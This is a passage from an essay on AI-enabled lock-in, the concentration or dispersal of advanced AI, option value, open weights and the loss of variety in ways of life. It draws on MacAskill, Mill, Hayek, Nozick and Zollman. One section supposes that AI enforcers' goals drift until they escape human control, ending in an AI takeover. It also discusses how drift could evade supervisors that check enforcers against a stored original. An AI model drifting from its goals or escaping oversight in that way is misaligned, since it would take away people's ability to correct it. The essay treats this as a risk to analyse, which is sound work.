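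In Econlib (2008), Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could persuade countries to unite, which could create the conditions for something worse. This warning is a problem for people who want a single world project to keep AI safe, although it doesn't show that their fears are exaggerated.

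A reader of the 2005 post objected that a world government would also leave a would-be despot without foreign enemies, which despots often use to justify emergency powers. Having no foreign enemies may make it harder to turn a free world government into a tyranny, but it would be little help against an existing tyranny.

Lock-in may not require a world government. MacAskill points out that two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to enforce it forever. If defence became much easier than attack, separate dictatorships could also coexist indefinitely because nobody could conquer them. Their subjects might see that life was better elsewhere, as Soviet officials did, but they would have little power to act on it.

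### Can anyone specify values precisely enough to preserve them?

Error correction can preserve a record of values perfectly, but it can't ensure that the record captures what its author meant. Those values also have to be applied to situations the author never imagined. MacAskill compares consulting a stored AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

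Madison and Hamilton disagreed about the Constitution within three years of its ratification. In 1791, Hamilton wanted a national bank, and Madison told Congress that the Constitution didn't permit one. As president in 1816, Madison signed a law creating a similar bank. Copies of the two men made in 1788 would have given conflicting rulings, and the copy of Madison would have lacked the experience that changed his position.

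An institution could break such ties by giving one interpreter the final say. If it feared that new ideas would change its values, it could also ban research in philosophy or even halt technological progress. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely.

Small errors in how the AI interpreted the founders' values would matter mainly to the founders. The AI would enforce slightly different values from the ones they wanted, but everyone else would be just as unable to change those values.

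### Would rulers want to freeze their values?

Many rulers have tried to make their values permanent. MacAskill gives the example of Mary I of England, who had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Mary wanted to settle England's religion but could not bind her successor. People with kinder values may also be tempted to make them permanent, because fascists could shape a future that is left open.

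But a ruler who had an incorruptible AI enforce his values would be bound by them even if he later changed his mind. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they couldn't revise. Dictators especially tend to dislike constitutions that bind them. A ruler who no longer aged could avoid the choice by staying in charge and revising his values whenever he liked, though his subjects would still have no way to change them.

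Rulers could also gain permanent power without deciding to in advance. A ruler who was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the chance instead stays at 10%, the regime will eventually fall, but it still has a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years because the periods keep doubling in length.

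The early steps might look reasonable. During an intelligence explosion, a government might introduce mass surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, but the same surveillance would also help it identify its opponents.

### Could errors or drift undo the lock-in?

Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure about alignment and drift than about storing information. They know of no convincing reason why AI systems' goals could not stay stable, but they can't rule out every source of change. They also expect alignment to be easier for a dominant institution, because it would have no competitors to rush it.

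The safeguards work best against errors that affect one copy at a time. The enforcers are all copies of one stored mind, so checking them against the original would preserve any mistake its makers had missed. The original might also approve a gradual change in the enforcers if each step looked minor, though supervisors that compared them with a much earlier version would be more likely to notice.

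Hacking is another danger. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because a highly centralised system could be a single point of failure.

These weaknesses make permanent rule by one group less likely, but they are unlikely to free the people it rules. If the AI enforcers' goals drifted far enough for them to escape their ruler's control, the likely result would be an AI takeover, and the AIs could use the same surveillance and weapons. People would regain their freedom only if the failure disabled the enforcers or if the enforcers' new goals happened to favour human freedom.

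Even people who worry about lock-in doubt parts of the case. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century, called his own main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that most forms of long-lasting totalitarianism probably wouldn't be truly perpetual. But a regime needn't be perpetual to be a catastrophe. If it had a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years.

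### Why well-meant values would be dangerous if frozen

In March 1861 the US Congress tried to prevent a civil war by approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred any future amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. If the 1861 amendment had been ratified, later generations could still have repealed or ignored it. They could not have done so if an army of AI systems had been enforcing it.

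People who thought they were being humane have supported other serious errors. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people officials considered mentally unfit. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure. Many doctors and social reformers believed such policies would prevent suffering.

People corrected these errors because the victims and their allies could eventually make themselves heard, and because younger people grew up with different views. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations forming values that their elders didn't fix in advance. A society that designed its children to share its beliefs would lose that source of correction, even without a dictator.

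Today's moral beliefs probably contain errors too, though nobody can be sure which beliefs are wrong. Suppose a thoughtful group holds ten important moral convictions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only about 60%, so making all ten permanent would carry about a 40% risk of locking in at least one serious error.

Values can also change for the worse, so some protections may be worth making permanent. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles, because its drafters had seen the Nazis destroy a democracy. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist every influence except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. This would protect people's ability to correct the institution's values without making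 those values permanent.

But a procedure contains moral judgements, including who may take part. Almost no women or enslaved people could vote in the United States in 1789. If an AI had permanently enforced that year's voting rules, the people with the strongest reasons to change them would have had no say. People now disagree about whether animals or AI systems have interests that count, and a voting system designed today could leave out beings whom later generations would want to include.

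How much harm a permanent mistake in values would do also depends on how many different values could lead to a very good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that only a narrow range could, and that even a society with abundant wealth could commit a moral catastrophe. If they are right, a group that made decent but imperfect values permanent would probably lose most of the future's potential value. If many sets of values would do almost equally well, making one of the better ones permanent would do much less harm, though people who disagreed with it would still have to live under it.

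## Is concentration harder to undo than dispersal?

If several independent actors hold advanced AI, they can later merge their projects or put one authority in charge of them all, but a single dominant actor would never have to share its power. Some people conclude that keeping advanced AI dispersed is safer while nobody knows which arrangement is better, because dispersal leaves both options open.

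MacAskill has made a similar argument about values. In passages quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill recommends keeping options open and preventing even small lock-ins. He thinks it would be worth humanity spending many centuries on moral questions before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin applies the argument to political institutions in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*. People can often leave a badly governed country, but nobody could emigrate from a world state. Somin observes that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises, despite constitutional limits. Even a democratic world government might become a dictatorship. If the chance of that were 1% each year, the chance within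 a century would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

Empires and federations have often broken up, which is the main reason United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 now. Independent states seldom unite voluntarily, and some that do soon separate, as Egypt and Syria did in 1961 after merging in 1958. History alone would suggest that concentration is easier to undo than dispersal. The argument that concentration is harder to undo therefore depends on the claim that AI would remove most of the causes that brought down past regimes.

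### What waiting is worth

A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it floods the valley now, it can't restore it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, being able to choose later has a separate value, which they called "quasi-option value". Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later compared making an irreversible investment to exercising a financial option. *Metis AI* (2026) explains that their theory implies the investment's expected benefits must be high enough to make up for losing the chance to wait.

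Suppose that concentrating advanced AI in one actor now is irreversible and has a 60% chance of a good outcome. If the world waits instead, there is a chance x that a catastrophe happens first. If it doesn't, people will know more, and the chance of a good outcome rises to 80%. Waiting therefore has a (1 − x) × 0.8 chance of a good outcome. If x is 15%, this is 68%, so waiting is better. The two choices are equally good if x is 25%.

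The chance of a good outcome could rise from 60% to 80% if waiting revealed whether concentration would turn out well. The actors would unite in the 60% of cases where it would, and stay separate in the other 40%. If half of those remaining cases also turned out well, the total would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The whole gain comes from avoiding concentration when it would have gone badly. If waiting exposed only half of the bad cases, the chance of a good outcome would rise only to 70%, and the break-even risk would fall to about 14%. If people learned nothing while they waited, or ignored what they learned, they would run the extra risk for no benefit.

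The risk also grows with the length of the wait. If a dispersed world had a 3% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk would pass 25% during the tenth year. At 1% a year, this would take more than 28 years.

Only catastrophes that prevent a later choice should count towards x. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment from recoverable disasters. If the chance of catastrophe were 30%, but humanity would recover from half of these catastrophes and then choose as well as before, x would be 15%. The example also treats every bad outcome as equally bad. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction might accept a risk above 25% to avoid tyranny.

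Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. Suppose a commitment is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10, so making it now is worth zero on average. Someone who waited to learn the result would commit only if it was a gain, and would gain 5 on average. If the possible gain and loss were both 20, committing now would still be worth zero on average, but waiting would be worth 10.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of how businesses adopt AI, proves a more general version of this result. It also finds that uncertainty can make a limited trial more attractive if the possible losses are small and the trial provides useful information. For example, rival AI projects might set up a joint safety laboratory while keeping their own models and the right to withdraw.

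### If the later choice is not free

The example so far assumes that the actors can still choose freely after waiting, but one of them may have taken control in the meantime. 80,000 Hours expects AI-enabled concentration of power to reinforce itself, because people who gain power will probably use it to secure their position. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* warns that delay lets the leading actors "cement difficult-to-reverse advantages". According to *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, other powers together could still outweigh Anthropic, but they may lose that ability before they can form an effective coalition.

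Suppose the choice remains open with probability f, and that if it doesn't, the chance of a good outcome is only 40%, because someone has taken control without agreement or safeguards. The overall chance of a good outcome from waiting becomes (1 − x) × (0.8f + 0.4(1 − f)).

| Chance that the choice stays open | Chance of a good outcome from waiting, if x is 15% | Break-even value of x |
|---|---|---|
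| 100% | 68% | 25% |
| 90% | 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 59.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 51% | 0% |

If waiting carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, it is better only if the choice has at least about a 76% chance of staying open. If that chance is 50%, waiting has no advantage even with no risk of catastrophe.

Governments could try to keep the choice open. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. They think measures like this, if well implemented, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely. Waiting is much better if a government can enforce such a rule than if it just hopes the companies will stay level.

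The length of a pause doesn't have to be set in advance. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that the leading country could pause development of the most advanced AI for one month, then use what it learned to decide whether to extend the pause. In his example, another month that raised the chance of a good later outcome from 70% to 71% would be worth an added risk of up to about 1.4%.

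One reader of MacAskill's post worried that people who want fast progress would oppose even a short pause if they expected it to become a long one. MacAskill also imagines a temporary world constitution that countries would renegotiate after a year, but another reader pointed out that the world could gradually become locked in if each temporary constitution lasted longer than the one before.

### What a dispersed world cannot undo

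Irreversible mistakes can also happen in a dispersed world. A war between AI powers could kill billions of people, and one group with an engineered virus might cause human extinction. Waiting would also have left humanity with no options if one of several competing projects built a misaligned system that killed everyone.

People have overestimated this kind of danger before. A participant in the discussion *Pause at least after unipolarity* recalls that in 1950 Bertrand Russell predicted a world government, a global war or a population collapse by 2000. None of these happened, although several countries acquired nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that rival powers can coexist longer than theorists expect, but the world may have been lucky, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

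Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of dispersal that nobody can reverse. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor use, cut off abusers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. That person can remove the safeguards, build the model into an autonomous agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

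Deleting a model's original download doesn't remove copies people have already made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers can't force users to install a fix, so a flaw discovered later may remain in products built on the model. Developers can add hidden marks to the weights or work out which model a modified copy came from, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says people can defeat both methods with some effort. It describes releasing a model in stages, starting with restricted access, so developers can watch for problems before they give up control.

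Restricted capabilities have spread quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks four months after OpenAI previewed o1. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap was shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) put the delay at a few months. Open models are probably further behind the strongest unreleased systems.

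Potentially dangerous knowledge has spread too. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Answering such questions is much easier than making a weapon, and the results suggest that OpenAI's release added little to what people could already download. But a developer can use the same reasoning to justify each new release, and no release can be undone.

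Nobody can recall published weights, which is also an advantage if the main fear is concentration. A government that later seized every AI company would still have trouble finding all the copies of a model on private computers. Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model and make people less dependent on a few providers. This protection would weaken as the published models fell behind newer ones, and anyone who controlled the supply of chips could limit how widely people used the published models.

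The option-value argument is a reason to prefer several projects to one, but also a reason to be cautious about publishing model weights. A company can publish a closed model later, but it can't make a published one private again. Each additional project may also bring less benefit. In the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note, a defender of multiple projects thought that two were probably better than one, but also better than six.

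Rivals that each control advanced AI may never agree to unite, even if all of them would benefit. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which is sympathetic to dispersal, accepts that competitors can get stuck in arrangements that are bad for everyone. It also mentions the concern that, if China catches up, the United States may lose its current chance to spread liberal values by taking a dominant position.

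In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a division of power could become permanent in space. If star systems were easy to defend, the first groups to settle them could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, which might leave little time to agree on a fairer division.

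### Could anyone believe a promise to return power?

Concentration would be less risky if a dominant actor would give up power when things went badly. In the example, concentrating control now has a 40% chance of a bad outcome. If the actor returned power in a quarter of those cases, and the world then had an 80% chance of a good outcome, the overall chance of a good outcome would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 68%, the same as waiting with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A promise to return power could therefore cancel the advantage of waiting even if it were kept only a quarter of the time.

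Concentration is more likely to go badly under a leader who is cruel, fanatical or badly informed, and such a leader is less likely than most to admit failure and resign. Even if half of all potential leaders would keep a promise to resign, far fewer than half might do so in the cases where concentration had gone badly.

An AI project leader's promise to share power later may be "time-inconsistent", the economists' term for a plan that its maker will have reason to abandon. Before the project becomes dominant, its leader needs employees, investors and allies, and the promise may help win them over. Once AI can do their work, the leader no longer needs their support. Even if the promise was sincere, the leader could decide that the public isn't ready or that the likely successors are dangerous. MacAskill also thinks dictators are less likely to reconsider their values, because they needn't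 listen to anyone who disagrees.

Napoleon became First Consul of France in 1799 for a ten-year term, made the position lifelong in 1802, and became emperor in 1804. George Washington resigned his military command in 1783 and left the presidency voluntarily in 1797. People who knew both men might have guessed which one would give up power, but an AI project could affect billions of people who know very little about its leader. Even Musk's close partners at OpenAI didn't want to rely on his assurance that his control would be temporary.

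OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* recalls James Madison's warning that written "parchment barriers" would not be enough to prevent tyranny. Madison and other American founders tried to balance power between institutions that could resist one another. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have used similar reasoning to explain why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. Elites who feared revolution could promise to help the poor, but nobody could hold them to this after the danger passed. Extending the vote was more convincing because it gave the poor some power immediately.

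An AI project could likewise make its promise more believable by giving something up at the start. For instance, it could publish its current weights, which it could not take back. But if progress was fast, the published model would be far behind the project's newest one within months. The project could instead give another government control of the chips it needed to keep improving its AI. That government could then enforce the promise, but the project would no longer be dominant.

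The same lack of trust makes it hard for rivals to unite. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered under the Baruch Plan to give them up after an international authority had taken control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Rival AI powers that considered a merger would face a similar problem, because each would have to trust whoever ran the joint project to keep sharing control. If such promises can't be relied on, a dominant actor is unlikely to return power, and independent actors are also unlikely to hand it over voluntarily. The option to unite later may then be worth much less than it seems.

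AI might eventually make some promises enforceable. MacAskill imagines two countries whose AI systems enforce a treaty between them. The countries could set the treaty to expire after a limited time. Each would need to verify that all of the other's systems would obey it, which would require much better methods for understanding what is inside a model. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a related idea from the researcher Andrew Critch, in which AI agents read one another's code and cooperate because they can predict how the others will act.

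A dominant actor could, in principle, build an AI that would stop obeying it on a fixed date. Outsiders would have to inspect the model and make sure the actor couldn't retrain or replace it before then. If the actor's own AI systems guarded the data centres, outsiders would have no independent way to prevent the actor from retraining or replacing the model.

In *AGI and World Government*, a note for Forethought, MacAskill warns that countries outside the first AGI project might steal its weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack it to avoid being ruled by it. He therefore recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. If those countries doubted the assurances, the project might face theft or attack long before it had a chance to honor them, even if it meant to.

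## What is lost when one authority decides how everyone may live?

Societies disagree about how to raise children, how much people should work, what they owe their parents and which technologies they should refuse. A single authority that controlled advanced AI could settle such questions for everyone, and it might do so out of kindness. Defenders of variety object that people differ, so a way of life that suits some will suit others badly. They also argue that nobody knows the best way to live, so people need to be able to try different ways and see how they turn out.

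### Mill, Hayek and Nozick on variety

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave two arguments for letting people live differently. He wanted "different experiments of living", as long as they didn't hurt others, so that people could see in practice what each way of life was worth. He expected only a few people to improve on established customs, but everyone else could learn from them. He also thought variety mattered even if it led to no discoveries. A sensible person's way of arranging his life is best, in Mill's view, "because it is his own mode". He thought it no easier to fit someone with a life than with a coat or a pair of boots.

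The argument from discovery weakens if the authority is very wise. Mill called diversity a good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing every side of the truth. If a superintelligence could work out which life would suit each person, people would have less need to experiment. But they would also get less practice in choosing, and Mill thought that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. He imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and thought that exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss.

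Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can gather all the knowledge an economy uses. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has an empty hold. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Statistics omit local details, so Hayek wanted the "man on the spot" to make decisions. He conceded that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but thought this was only a small part of the problem.

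An AI system that talked with billions of people every day might learn much of what Hayek thought a planner could not. He allowed that a single mind with all the information was "just conceptually possible". However, people often don't know what they want until they have to choose, and they may lie to an authority that uses their answers to allocate goods. Hayek was also arguing against central planning, which a dominant AI company could avoid by selling its AI's services to millions of independent firms that prices would still coordinate. He might still have worried, since he described monopoly as a halfway house between competition and central planning.

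Robert Nozick applied similar thinking to whole communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asked whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people could found any community that others were willing to join. Some communities might be strict or even communist, but their members could leave. Unattractive communities would therefore lose people to better ones.

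### When shared evidence misleads everyone

Communities find errors only if they can observe one another, so sealed-off communities would preserve variety but correct few errors. But too much observation can also be a problem, as Zollman showed with a model of scientific research in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

He begins with four medical researchers, A to D, who know an old treatment well and must decide whether a new one is better. Each uses the treatment she thinks is probably better, and only C and D favour the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both of their trials happen to go slightly against it. The researchers agree that a trial has a 40% chance of such a result if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each bad result therefore multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds.

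| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing only her own results | After seeing everyone's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If the researchers share their results, all four beliefs fall below 50%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and since using the old one gives them no information about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D doesn't hear about C's trial, she keeps trying the new treatment, and her next trial has a 60% chance of giving the correct result.

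Zollman then simulated larger groups. When each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, the group found the better treatment more often than when everyone saw all the results, but it took much longer. Limited sharing kept a run of bad luck from discouraging the whole group at once.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limited sharing has this advantage only in a small range of conditions. Zollman had studied treatments with nearly equal success rates, such as 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, groups that shared everything were right 99.12% of the time and needed about 20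 rounds, while groups that shared little were right 100% of the time but needed 1,977.

Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that variety helps with hard problems but not with easy ones. He cites several experiments in which groups sometimes solved difficult problems better when their members knew less about one another's work. He also warns that keeping people apart slows agreement and can polarise them. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) similarly reports that sparse connections helped groups of AI agents with tasks that needed varied search, while dense connections helped with tasks that needed pooled information.

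Questions about how to live often seem hard to settle by comparing countries. There are only about 200 of them, a new school system or family law may take decades to show its effects, and many other things change in the meantime. Some comparisons are much easier. By the 1980s it was clear, without a long series of trials, that West Germans were richer and freer than East Germans.

Rosenstock and her colleagues varied how much the researchers told one another but always let each one choose which treatment to use, so their result weakens the case for isolating communities much more than the case for letting them make their own decisions. Zollman's simulated researchers start with random beliefs, so each has an even chance of favouring the better treatment. If one authority with a single such belief decided for everyone, half the time nobody would ever try the better treatment. If ten researchers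 decide separately, the chance that none of them tries it at the start is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

A good reply to this calculation is that a sensible authority would run experiments before it decided. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes tried the option they thought worse. When they did so often, such as 35% of the time, groups that shared everything did better than groups that shared little. Individuals also tend to experiment too little, because each bears the harm of a failure while everyone benefits from a success. An authority could fund the experiments that individuals avoid, but it would have much less reason to test whether people would be better off without it.

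### Did political division help Europe?

Mill thought Europe owed its progress to a "plurality of paths". Its classes and nations were very different, and although each tried to make the others follow its own way, none succeeded for long.

Walter Scheidel developed a modern version of this argument in *Escape from Rome* (2019). No state after Rome ruled most Europeans, whereas Chinese dynasties repeatedly reunited most of their region. Scheidel argues that Europe's rulers had to compete for revenue, weapons and skilled people, and that none could suppress a new idea everywhere.

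The economic historian Joel Mokyr adds in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that division alone would not have been enough. Europe's scholars also read the same books, wrote to one another across borders and could move if a ruler turned against them. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, a Dutch publisher printed his last major book in Leiden. Scholars shared their findings widely while each government decided separately what to allow.

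When authorities decide separately, one can also back a plan that another's experts rejected for good reasons. Portugal's advisers turned down Columbus's proposal to sail west to Asia, correctly judging that he had badly underestimated the distance. Spain paid for the voyage anyway, and he reached a continent that neither he nor the advisers expected, with catastrophic results for the people who already lived there.

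Critics point out that India was also divided for long periods and did not industrialise first, and that Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it pulled ahead. Song dynasty China developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and paper money under one government, though it had powerful neighbours. Mill's claim that China had stood still for thousands of years was wrong. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz attributes much of Britain's growth to its accessible coal and to resources from the Americas.

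Europe's division created the competition that supposedly made it rich, but it also led to terrible wars. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed several million people, and the First World War killed more than 15 million. The economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that unity gave China lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but made it more vulnerable to occasional disasters that greatly reduced its population. Europe's history offers some support for variety, but it is a single case, and Europe's wealth has several plausible causes.

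### Are language models making people's ideas more alike?

Technology might reduce variety even if no authority tried to. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how similar each pair was, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of requests, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

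Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

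Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, so it is unknown whether human writers would vary more. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

Experiments with people provide better evidence that AI narrows human expression. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He in which people who used a model trained on human feedback wrote essays that were more alike and less varied in content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Each writer gains by accepting the suggestions, so writing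 as a whole could become less varied even if no one wants that.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which writers from varied language backgrounds produced a more varied pool of metaphors. When they had AI assistance, this benefit survived only if people came up with the ideas themselves. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which models affected the views and judgements people expressed, so models may influence opinions as well as style.

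These findings suggest that competition between AI companies may not preserve variety. Jiang's team found a similarity of 0.81 between a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from its American rival OpenAI. A single owner could also choose to make its model's answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. But a sole owner could instead make answers more uniform for everyone at once. All of this evidence concerns writing, so it gives little indication of whether people who use the same AI would come to live in the same way.

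### How many people need a say?

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number with a say by eight orders of magnitude. Extending representation from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more, or nearly two if the starting point is exactly a hundred million. A coalition of democracies would therefore achieve most of the gain that a world democracy could.

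MacAskill adds that including everyone might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a shared AI project.

Whether the argument works depends on why more people should be represented. If each person has an equal claim to a say, orders of magnitude are the wrong measure, because going from one ruler to a hundred million people gives a say to only about 1% of humanity. The other 99% get one only in the step from there to everyone.

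If the aim is to include many different moral views, the first increases in group size matter most. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a certain view. A random group of 5,000 people would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5000) of including someone who holds it, so a hundred million people would be far more than necessary. But a coalition of rich democracies is not a random sample of the world's people, so a view that is common in Nigeria or Indonesia might have almost no supporters in the coalition, however many voters it had.

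Representation also doesn't guarantee variety, because even a very large electorate can impose one way of life on everyone. An autocrat might leave people alone, and Mill thought that even despotism "does not produce its worst effects" while individuality survives under it.

### Could one authority protect variety?

The main reply to all these arguments is that a single authority wouldn't have to make people alike. It could use its power only to prevent war, mass murder and the spread of dangerous weapons, and otherwise let communities live as they chose. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for this.

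Such an authority might even protect variety better than independent states do. States sometimes conquer their neighbours, persecute minorities or forbid people to leave. Nozick's framework needs someone to stop communities from attacking one another and holding members against their will. Central governments have sometimes played this role. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black students could attend a school that the state's governor had tried to keep white.

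Powerful governments can also tolerate people who reject most of what their neighbours value. Several hundred thousand Amish live in the United States, and most of them avoid cars and electricity from the grid. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school after the eighth grade. The Amish have no army, so the government does not tolerate them out of fear. But courts can overrule that government's officials, and voters can dismiss its leaders.

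A world authority would still have to decide which differences were acceptable. It would probably forbid communities from developing their own advanced AI, since a rival AI could threaten everyone. Communities might then all rely on the authority's system for medicine, teaching and advice. If the writing experiments are a guide, communities that were legally free to differ could gradually become more alike. The authority could reduce this danger by giving each community a model trained on its own traditions, but it would still choose how far those models could depart from the authority's values.

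If one world authority set common rules but left schools and marriage laws to each community, communities could compare their own practices with each other's, but they would have no other world authority's rules to compare with the common ones. An error in the common rules would therefore be harder to notice than an error in one community's customs.

### What would make the authority keep its word?

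In 1598 Henry IV of France gave Protestants civil rights and limited freedom of worship in the Edict of Nantes, which he declared perpetual and irrevocable. He also let them keep garrisons in dozens of towns. A royal army took La Rochelle, their main stronghold, in 1628, and the next year the crown abolished their military rights but left them free to worship. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. Around 200,000 Protestants escaped to England, the Dutch Republic, Prussia and elsewhere, although he had forbidden them to leave.

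French kings tolerated Protestants for 56 years after the Protestants lost the means to defend themselves, so a ruler may keep a promise for decades without being forced to. But the promise lasted only until a king decided to break it. The refugees survived as a community because other states took them in, and under a world authority they would have had nowhere to go.

Mill argued that dissenters need the protection of some "substantive power in society" that is itself opposed to the majority. Under a world authority, that power might be a court with its own forces, or communities that controlled some of the chips that ran the authority's AI. Either could protect different ways of life only if it could defeat the authority in a serious dispute, and then the authority's control would no longer be complete. Nozick faced a similar problem with the central authority in his framework, and admitted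 that he had little to add to the usual ideas about federations and checks and balances.

The founders could instead build an AI that protected variety whatever later leaders wanted. They would have to define in advance whom it protected, and any moral error in that definition might become permanent. Even Mill would have been an unreliable guide. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and he wrote in the first chapter of *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern people he called barbarians, provided it was meant to improve them. An AI that enforced his principles as he stated them in 1859 might have denied much of Asia the right to its own experiments in living.

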